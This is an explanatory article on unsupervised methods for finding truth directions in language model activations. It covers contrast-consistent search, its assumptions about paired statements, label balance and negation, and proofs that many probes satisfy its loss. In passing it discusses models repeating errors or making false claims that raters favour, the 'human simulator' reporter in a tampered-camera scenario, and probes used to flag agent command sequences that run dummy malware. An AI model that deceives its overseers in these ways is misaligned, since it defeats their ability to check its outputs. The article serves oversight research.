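# Assumptions built into unsupervised truth-direction discovery

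## Finding what a model represents as true without labels

Unsupervised truth-direction discovery is a family of methods for finding what a language model encodes as true. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. To calculate these probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The methods search the activations for a direction along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other, without using any statements that a person has labeled true or false.

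The best known of these methods is contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed it and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. Instead of labeled answers, CCS uses the logical requirement that a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Researchers still disagree about how much that requirement can accomplish.

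### Why do without labels?

A model's reply to a question may not show what it represents as true, because the common forms of training aim at something other than truth. Asking "Are cats mammals?" works well enough, but a model trained to continue human text will also repeat human errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, notes that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings, which can teach it to produce errors that the raters fail to notice. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. The model may already be able to answer correctly, so they did not expect larger models alone to solve the problem.

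Three years later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from the same two worries in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Models may copy mistakes, and they may make false claims that raters like. The paper can cite work from 2025 for each.

Avoiding human labels matters most for questions that people judge badly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Labels from five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test posts. An unsupervised method, which had a model generate its own labels and kept those that were consistent with one another, reached 80%, as high as training on the correct answers. Prompting the same model with the annotators' labels did worse.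 The method looks for a coherent set of labels and does not use the model's activations, so the result does not test CCS, but the two methods are related and have the same motive (Burns is a co-author).

Answers in the blog example can be checked because the bloggers had reported their own gender. For a question beyond all human ability, nobody has a known correct answer to check against.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argue that the problem with poor labels goes beyond their being less useful than good ones. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it while a tampered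 camera continues to show a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. The model therefore contains information that the video doesn't show, which Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge.

Suppose the designers train an add-on, a "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using human answers for situations simple enough for people to judge. A reporter could do well by translating the predictor's own state into human terms, or by working out what a person watching the video would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. Both give the same answers when people judge correctly, so training on those cases gives the translator no advantage. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. ARC describes the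 core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and training on labels from fallible judges can produce the wrong mapping.

This argument shows only that labelled training could fail, not that it does fail in practice. There is also a serious case for training on easy questions, which people can label reliably, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues themselves found this plausible at first, before they constructed the vault counterexample. Canavan and colleagues tested such easy-to-hard training alongside unsupervised methods, on data meant to resemble real use, and found that no technique of either kind performed reliably. The case for dropping labels therefore rests on a risk that labels carry, and it does not show that unsupervised methods are less risky.

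### Activations, probes and latent knowledge

Given the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. CCS usually uses the activation of the last token, here "Yes", because by that point the model has processed the question and the proposed answer together.

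An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is given by one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a single score. A linear probe computes this score and then converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. If there is a truth direction, some set of weights gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a high probability and "Are cats mammals? No" a low one, and the same weights also distinguish right answers from wrong ones for questions about sums or capital cities.

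In supervised training, a researcher collects many statements with correct labels and adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is labeled "true", so if the probe outputs 0.3 for it, the researcher adjusts the weights to raise that output. The accuracy this probe reaches on new questions is called the supervised ceiling, and it is the usual yardstick for methods that don't use labels. In unsupervised training, the researcher has only the same activations. Any choice of weights gives the cat statement some score, but there is no label to check that score against, so the method needs another criterion for choosing the weights.

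Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a model's weights, which does not require that the model believe anything. This knowledge is latent in the sense that the model's output need not express it. For example, a model could answer "No" to the cat question because the preceding prompt was full of wrong answers, while its activations still separated the true cat statement from the false one. A method that reads activations might then recover information missing from the output.

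Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) can work only if the model's activations contain the relevant information in a readable form. Burns and colleagues say this means a supervised probe on the same activations would also have to work. In their account, the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must actually do so while processing it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold.

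### CCS in five steps

CCS leaves the language model's own weights untouched and trains only a small probe on top of it.

1. **Build pairs.** From each yes-no question, make two texts: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true, and nobody records which.
2. **Read activations.** Run both texts through the model and keep the activation of the last token of each.
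3. **Subtract means.** The two texts differ in truth, but they also differ in a much more obvious way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the average from each of them. Then do the same, separately, for the "No" texts.
4. **Train the probe.** Adjust its weights until the two probabilities in each pair add up to nearly one and stay away from one half. For the cat pair, 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No" would do nicely. So would 0.05 for "Yes" and 0.95 for "No".
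5. **Answer new questions.** Build a pair from the new question, take the probability of the "Yes" text and one minus the probability of the "No" text, and average them. With 0.9 and 0.2 the average is 0.85. Training leaves open whether a high value means "Yes" or "No", so someone has to choose; Burns and colleagues took whichever reading scored better on the test questions.

Training uses the cat pair only as two texts that contradict each other, so it doesn't correct the probe for classifying cats as non-mammals, as long as the probe does so consistently. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds on this scheme, with "Cats are mammals" as the affirmative half of a pair, and says the probe's output can be interpreted as "the model's internal estimate of the truth". That is a strong interpretation of a number produced by training for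 consistency, and the justification for it goes back to a claim made in 2022.

### The claim and its first test

Burns and colleagues base their method on the claim that truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". A feature here is any property of the text that the activations encode, such as its topic or tone.

The claim is that few other features are likely to have these properties, not that truth alone has them. Truth has them almost as a matter of logic, at least for clear-cut questions, since cats cannot both be and not be mammals. Whether few other features have them depends on what language models happen to encode, and the method relies heavily on there being few. If only truth and a couple of other features pass the test, a probe that passes has probably found truth or something near it, but if a great many pass, the probe's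 success is weak evidence of which one it has found. Farquhar and colleagues reject the claim that such features are few and offer proofs that arbitrary features satisfy the same structure.

Burns and colleagues supported the claim with experiments and did not try to count the rivals. Their main experiment measured how often the probe gets the answer right. They ran CCS on six models and ten datasets. Some of the datasets contain questions of fact or common sense, while others involve judging whether a film review is positive, what a news item is about, or which ending suits a story. The researchers rewrote every task as a choice between two answers, balanced the labels so that guessing would score 50%, and used about nine prompt wordings for each dataset. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained the probe on 60% of them without labels, and tested it on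 the rest.

Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which are found by giving the model a question without worked examples and taking the answer it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so they calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. Calibration alone raised the mean accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a supervised probe on the same activations reached 83.7%.

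| Model (year of the publication cited) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| T5 (2020) | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA (2020) | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| DeBERTa (2021) | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T0 (2021), left out of the mean | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| **Mean of the first five** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |

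The means exclude T0 because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. Its zero-shot accuracy matches the supervised ceiling, which is about what one would expect given that training.

CCS's average gain of four points over calibrated zero-shot answers is well above the standard error from sampling the questions, which Burns and colleagues put at no more than about 0.8 points. But the gain is uneven across models. T5 accounts for most of it, with a gain of nearly 13 points. Without T5 the average gain falls to just under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS does worse than the calibrated answers. Overall, CCS closes roughly a quarter of the gap between the calibrated answers and a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varies about half as much as that of zero-shot answers when the prompt is reworded.

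The four-point gain surprised people less than how far the probe scored above chance. Though trained without labels, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 71% of the time. Further tests, on other tasks and under misleading prompts, suggested that it was doing more than repeating the model's output.

These results are old, since the six models date from 2019 to 2021. GPT-J, the only one that generates text the way today's chatbots do, has six billion parameters. RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions without preparation, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on a labelled dataset of textual inference to obtain a zero-shot score. In 2025, Wen and colleagues described the experiments as "simple toy settings". Canavan and colleagues have since run CCS on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

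All ten datasets used in 2022 had answer keys, so it was possible to measure that 71.2% of the answers were right. The method is intended for questions without answer keys, where Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail silently because its users would have nothing to compare its answers with. They would have to rely on the choices that selected the direction: the pairs, the subtraction of means, the requirement that probabilities be consistent and confident, and the decision about which end counts as true. These choices take the place of labels, which raises the question of whether they already contain the answer.

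## What the paired statements assume

CCS receives no labels, so it can learn about truth only from the difference between the two texts in a pair. A researcher has to write those texts, choose the token at which to read the activations, and remove differences unrelated to truth. The method works only under certain conditions, one of which is that about half of the correct answers are "Yes". That condition held in the 2022 experiments because the researchers balanced the labels.

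### Building a pair

Burns and colleagues require only that a question have two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Yes" and "No" for a general question or "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. Other pairs don't need a question. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives the examples of "Grass is green" paired with "Grass is not green", and "Between green and blue, grass is" followed by either colour.

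Burns and colleagues subtract means so that truth is the main difference left between the two texts of a pair. This assumes that the texts differ in no important way other than the answer word and truth. Schouten and Bloem state the more general assumption that the two inputs should differ mainly, and ideally only, in the feature the researcher is looking for.

The two statements in a real pair rarely differ only in truth. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, but it is also the answer most people would give, so a probe that measured popular opinion would do just as well on this pair as one that measured truth. Truth and popular opinion differ on a question such as "Do people use only ten per cent of their brains?", where the correct answer is "No" but many people would say "Yes". Even then, the two answers are opposites in popularity as well as in truth. Some datasets add other differences. In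 COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the two answers often differ in sentiment.

### Reading at the answer word or at the full stop

The two texts have different answer words, so the activations at that word would differ even if the model did not represent which answer was right. If both texts end with a full stop, their final tokens are identical, and any difference between the activations there must come from earlier in the text. The full stop might therefore seem the better place to read the activations.

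Schouten and Bloem tried both places on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They compared CCS, run from 30 random starting points, with PCA on pair differences, a simpler method that Burns and colleagues also proposed. This method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. The table gives the accuracies for five of the datasets, with the median of the 30 runs for CCS.

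| Dataset | CCS, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, answer word | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 92% | 100% | 56% |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 98% | 99% | 51% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 93% | 94% | 53% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

On the first three datasets, PCA falls almost to chance when the activations are read at the full stop, while CCS remains accurate. The activations there still contain information about truth. The direction with the second-greatest variance correctly classifies 97% of the city statements and 92% of the Amazon reviews, and the fourth direction reaches 94% on the comparisons. Some other difference between the members of each pair has become larger than the difference in truth. Whether a pair differs mainly in truth therefore depends on both its wording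 and the position at which the activations are read.

### What mean subtraction removes

In symbols, the centring of the "Yes" and "No" halves of the dataset looks like this:

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(xᵢ⁺) is the activation of the "Yes" text for question i, and μ⁺ is the mean of all the "Yes" activations. φ(xᵢ⁻) and μ⁻ are the same quantities for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean stops the "Yes" and "No" activations from forming separate clusters. Burns and colleagues subtract the means separately for each prompt wording. They also rescale the activations, but the method works without that step.

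Subtracting the mean of one half removes only what the texts in that half have in common. If ending in "Yes" shifts every activation by the same amount, the subtraction removes the shift completely, but any variation in the shift from question to question remains. Similarly, the subtraction removes only the average of any unwanted third difference, such as popularity.

It also removes the average of truth, which is where label balance comes in. A simple model makes the effect visible. Suppose that truth contributes +1 to the activation of a true text along some direction and −1 to that of a false one, and that a share q of the "Yes" texts are true. The average truth of the "Yes" texts is then q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Subtracting it leaves a true "Yes" text at 2(1 − q) and a false one at −2q. The "No" partner of each text ends up at the same distance from zero on the other side. Within a pair,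 the difference is therefore 4(1 − q) if the right answer is "Yes" and −4q if it is "No". These differences average zero, and their variance is

q × [4(1 − q)]² + (1 − q) × [4q]² = 16q(1 − q).

| Share of "Yes" answers that are true (q) | Difference if "Yes" is right | Difference if "No" is right | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
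| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | about 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | no such pairs | 0 |

As long as q stays below 1, every pair in this model remains in the right order, and its two members remain equally far from zero. Without noise, a perfect probe would lose no accuracy. But at q = 0.9, nine pairs in ten have a difference of only 0.4, compared with 2 in a balanced dataset, so a small disturbance is enough to reverse their order. At q = 1 every difference is zero, and there is nothing left to find. The variance matters directly for PCA on pair differences, because that method picks the direction of greatest variance.

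### When most of the answers are the same

Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed this dependence while trying to replicate the 2022 results. The balance they mean is how often the true text in a pair is the "Yes" text, which can vary between datasets. True and false texts are always equally common, since each pair has one of each.

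They work through two small cases on paper. If every "Yes" is right, subtraction puts the average true text and the average false text at the same point along the truth direction, and they expect every unsupervised method of the 2022 paper to score 50%. If only a third of the "Yes" texts are true, one pair in three changes order in their drawing, so a probe with exactly the right direction would score at most 66.7%. The formula above produces no reversals because it gives all true texts the same value, while the values in the drawing vary, as they would in a real model.

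To test this in practice, Angsten and Hays took some of the original models and datasets and discarded questions with one answer or the other to make the labels uneven. They measured accuracy and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). On the IMDB film reviews, both measures fell considerably once the balance reached 20/80. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they fell considerably only at 10/90. In the simple model, truth still contributes 64% of its greatest possible variance at 20/80 and 36% at 10/90. CCS can evidently lose a good deal of the truth signal before its performance drops much, and Angsten and Hays found its robustness on some datasets surprising. How much it can lose depends on what else varies among the pairs, which the formula leaves out.

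Their objection in principle is harder to answer. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so a method that needs balance isn't fully unsupervised. Knowing the right proportion wouldn't be enough, because one also has to know which questions to discard. The intended uses of such methods also tend to involve unbalanced data. Angsten and Hays imagine asking whether each of many proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity, and one hopes the answer would nearly always be "No".

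Canavan and colleagues tested imbalance again in 2026 on newer models, and their results only partly fit the theory. Their first dataset contains model-written solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each text gives a solution, then "I think this claim is", followed by a positive or negative answer word. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well the resulting probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set.

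CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as expected, but when trained on only incorrect solutions they did as well as with a balanced set or better. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising, and it contradicts the formula, which gives exactly zero whether all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect. If every solution is wrong, every positive text is false and every negative one is true, so subtracting the means should remove truth along with the answer word.

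The assumption most likely to fail is that truth is always +1 or −1. If the model represents some solutions as more clearly wrong than others, truth varies even within a set of wrong solutions, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove that variation. The variance due to truth is then four times the variance of these graded values, whatever their average. Correct solutions may vary less in truth than incorrect ones, which can contain one small error or be wrong from the first line. That would produce the asymmetry, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

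The second dataset is closer to the intended use. It contains sequences of ten computer commands, some from an AI system doing its assigned task and some from one that also downloads and runs dummy malware. The task is to judge whether a sequence looks suspicious. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. At 99% and 100%, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe they had trained on simple labelled comparisons instead of these sets. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. CCS reached only 0.75 on the 8B model even with a balanced set, so the ceiling of 0.75 doesn't by itself measure how much the imbalance lowered performance. The data also contain a clue unrelated to malice, since a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones.

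As a remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier, for example by asking the model directly, and then resampling the training set according to the guesses. Asking the model relies on its output, which CCS was supposed to avoid, but only for a rough count of the labels.

### Negation is a feature too

Using every statement twice, once as it stands and once negated, also balances the answers without requiring anyone to guess them. For example, "This plan is safe" is paired with "This plan is not safe". When "Yes" is appended to both, exactly one of the resulting texts is true, so q equals 0.5 regardless of how many plans are safe. But half of the statements then contain "not", and a language model represents negation as well as truth.

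*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) starts from Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 report that classifiers that detect lies from a model's activations may fail on negated statements. Three properties of a statement help explain why: whether it is true, whether it affirms or denies something (which linguists call its polarity), and whether the claim would be true without any "not".

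| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Plain claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | affirmative | right |
| Paris is in Spain | false | affirmative | wrong |
| Paris is not in France | false | negated | right |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | negated | wrong |

Each statement has the same truth value as its plain claim in the first two rows and the opposite value in the last two. Bürger and colleagues found that activations contain one direction for the truth of the statement and another for the truth of the plain claim. Their general truth direction points from false to true in all four rows. Their polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones, so it matches the last column.

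A classifier trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the general truth direction from the polarity-sensitive one, and will generally learn a mixture of the two. Suppose the mixture contains an amount g of the general direction and an amount p of the polarity-sensitive one. Truth then moves the score in proportion to g + p on affirmative statements and g − p on negated ones, because the polarity-sensitive part changes sign. If p is larger than g, a classifier that was excellent on affirmative statements ranks negated ones backwards.

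Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional arrangement in several models, including Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. A classifier that uses both directions separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem later replicated the finding in Llama-2 with a different method. For each city in a dataset, they took all four kinds of statement from the table above, formed the six possible pairs, and searched simultaneously for several directions along which the members of the pairs differ. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated right plain claims from wrong ones, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The three directions are at right angles to one another. Polarity therefore has its own direction, in addition to the one in which it interacts with truth.

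How a pair of opposites is constructed affects which features a probe could pick up instead of truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have the same polarity but differ in both truth and the plain claim. A probe can satisfy the consistency requirement with either feature or any mixture of the two, and the error appears only when someone applies the probe to a negated statement. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same plain claim, so a probe that followed it would give both the same value and fail the requirement. Polarity does change in this pair, but it changes in the same way in every such pair, so mean subtraction should remove most of it. Pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" are harder to classify because their form doesn't show whether the model treats an appended "No" as a negation of the statement before it.

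Even a clean negation may not turn an activation into its mirror image. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares separately estimated directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 models. If both lay on one axis, their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, would be about −1. Every probe gave directions less opposed than that. Estimation error could explain part of the gap, but the probe that performed and generalised better showed less opposition than the other, which would be unexpected if the gap were only noise. CCS looks for only one direction, which can still separate true from false under these conditions but will miss whatever in the two directions isn't simply opposite.

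### Testing a probe with both polarities

Negation can also be used to check a finished probe. If a probe measures truth, its values should remain coherent when a statement is negated. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, November 2025) introduces two metrics based on this idea and applies them to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

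Their material consists of statements about social groups, in pairs of one harmful and one safe statement. One dataset has 625 pairs that differ by a "not", and another has 622 pairs that mix negations with free rewordings. The word "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones in the first dataset, so its mere presence gives little away. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which makes four texts per pair. At every layer of every model, the researchers trained a CCS probe on these texts and recorded its four probabilities. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ for the harmful one. The two metrics are

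Polar Consistency = ½ × [(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

Contradiction Index = S⁺H⁺ + S⁻H⁻

Agreeing with a statement should be equivalent to rejecting its opposite, so S⁺ should be close to H⁻, and S⁻ to H⁺. Polar Consistency is then close to zero. It becomes negative if the probe prefers the safe statement under one answer word and the harmful one under the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are simulated examples from the paper, and the last follows from the formulas.

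| Case | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| One half throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows score almost the same on these metrics, so the metrics measure coherence but not which statement the probe favours. The last row has perfect Polar Consistency although the probe has learned nothing. Sadiekh and colleagues know that the metric can fail in this way and warn against relying on any one measure. They add a third metric, which is how accurately the probe's scores separate safe statements from harmful ones.

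That accuracy was often modest. In the models with at least two billion parameters, 52.4% of layers exceeded 0.625 and 28% reached 0.75. In the smaller models, 19% of layers reached 0.625 and only 1.6% reached 0.75. Where the large models did reach 0.75, the median Polar Consistency was 0.055 and the median Contradiction Index was 0.410. That Contradiction Index is closer to the 0.5 of a probe that has learned nothing than to the 0.17 of the ideal example. Probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29 would produce it, so these probes tend to favor one statement in a pair with only moderate confidence.

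The more informative part of the study is a control in which the researchers replaced every "not" in a copy of the negation dataset with the meaningless string "ttt". If the probes had responded only to the presence of an extra word, the metrics should have changed little. In the large models, Polar Consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322, compared with only 0.030 and 0.073 between the two datasets with real negations. Other replacements, such as "moo", "432" and a row of slashes, also reduced accuracy wherever it had started at 0.625 or higher, although their effects on the two metrics in small models followed no clear pattern. The probes on the larger models therefore seem to depend on what "not" means.

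The metrics assume that rejecting one statement in a pair means accepting the other, but this isn't true of every pair. The paper describes the negation dataset as built strictly by negation, yet its sample pairs include "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Someone could reasonably reject both statements, but a probe that did the same would look contradictory under the metrics.

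Truth and harmlessness also coincide throughout the data, since the safe statement always counts as the one to accept. A probe that measured hostility towards a group and handled "not" correctly would lose its coherence in the "ttt" control, just as a truth probe would. In a version of DeBERTa tuned to detect hate speech, the separation between safe and harmful statements looked much the same in all three datasets, including the one without any working negations. Sadiekh and colleagues attribute this to such models reading text in both directions at once, but we would expect the same result if the probe had found hostile vocabulary.

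## What the consistency loss requires and what satisfies it

Once the pairs are ready, CCS looks for a truth direction by making one number, the loss, as small as possible. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text of a question and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Burns and colleagues add two terms for each pair:

consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The confidence term squares the smaller output, so it is zero when at least one output is zero. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

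| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both terms are necessary because a constant probe can minimize either one alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss.

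### The laws behind the two terms

The consistency term comes from probability theory, where the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

The confidence term requires more than that law does. Before a cup final, a bookmaker can be certain that one of the two teams will win and still give each a probability of one half. The consistency term already covers the requirement that one answer be right, since it penalizes (0, 0) as much as (1, 1). The confidence term adds a requirement to commit to one answer on every question, which no law of logic supports. This is reasonable only if the questions have definite answers and the model has computed them.

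### Sixteen perfect probes for four questions

There are 16 ways to answer the four questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", "Is Paris in Spain?" and "Is grass green?" with "Yes" or "No", and only one of them is entirely correct. Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for each of these 16 sets of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with a loss of zero.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any of the 16 labellings and write h for its answer to a question, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Let the probe output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The consistency term is then

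[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.

The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, since both terms are squares. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives ½ × (h + h) = h, so the probe returns the answers we chose at the start.

The table shows five of the 16 labellings, each produced by a simple rule.

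| Rule for answering "Yes" | Cats | Sum | Paris | Grass | Right answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is "Yes" | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| The answer is "No" | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| The question names an animal | Yes | No | No | No | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| The question contains a number | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 4 | 0 |

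The theorem holds because the loss is a sum over pairs, and no term involves more than one pair. The cat pair has two perfect settings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so does the grass pair. The setting chosen for the cat pair doesn't affect the loss for either setting of the grass pair. Each further question doubles the number of perfect labellings, so the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues drew from most of their datasets allow 2⁶⁰⁰ perfect labellings.

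The proof's probe for "names an animal" outputs 1 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and for "Is grass green? No", and 0 for the other text of each pair. It follows an exclusive-or feature, whose value depends on whether two other features agree. Here, those features are whether the question names an animal and whether the text ends in "Yes". A plain animal detector would instead output 1 for both cat texts, which gives a loss of 2.

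### Flipping an imperfect probe

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because the function that turns a score into a probability only approaches those values. Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that any such probe, once trained, can be altered to give exactly the answers in any labelling without changing its loss. The altered probe keeps the original outputs wherever the original answer agrees with the labelling. Wherever the original answer disagrees, the altered probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

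They prove this for a corrected version of the loss, and one pair of outputs shows why the correction matters. Suppose a probe outputs (0.9, 0.2). Its averaged answer is 0.85, or "Yes". Flipping both outputs gives (0.1, 0.8), with an averaged answer of 0.15, or "No".

| | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Original confidence term | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Original loss** | **0.05** | **0.02** |
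| Symmetrised confidence term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Symmetrised loss** | **0.02** | **0.02** |

The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If a probe has to give the same output to every text, its original loss is lowest, at 0.2, when that output is 0.4, although nothing about truth makes 0.4 better than 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues therefore square the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead. This symmetrised term counts outputs near 0 and near 1 equally, and replacing each output p in a pair with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged.

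The asymmetry in the original loss doesn't favour truth either. Flipping a pair lowers the loss when the two outputs add up to more than one and raises it when they add up to less, regardless of which answer is right.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems prove that certain probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may never find them. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that the loss does not logically single out truth. If CCS finds truth, they say, it must be because the procedure as a whole, including the probe, the prompt and the optimiser, happens to favour truth among many solutions that satisfy the loss equally well. They also think the burden of proof lies with the defenders of CCS, since nobody has shown that linear probes should be expected to find knowledge without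 also finding many other things.

The paper compares this result with a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that a method can't identify disentangled representations from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A disentangled representation has one coordinate for each underlying factor in the data, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture. Suppose, for example, that two independent factors follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two factors, but the new coordinates are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which one uses the real factors.

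The analogy with CCS is close but not exact, because a contrast pair contains information that ordinary unlabelled data lack: someone built its two texts to be opposites. That information reduces the possible settings of each pair to two. It doesn't show how the settings of different pairs are related, which is the ambiguity in Theorem 1.

### What a linear probe rules out

In practice, the probe is required to be linear, so it can't treat each pair separately. It has to use the same weights to produce the outputs for cats and for grass. How much this rules out depends on the number of training pairs and the number of dimensions in the activations.

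A linear probe turns a score of zero into a probability of one half, and opposite scores into probabilities that add up to one. As Schouten and Bloem point out, the consistency term is therefore zero only if the two texts in each pair have exactly opposite scores, which puts them on opposite sides of the probe's boundary and equally far from it.

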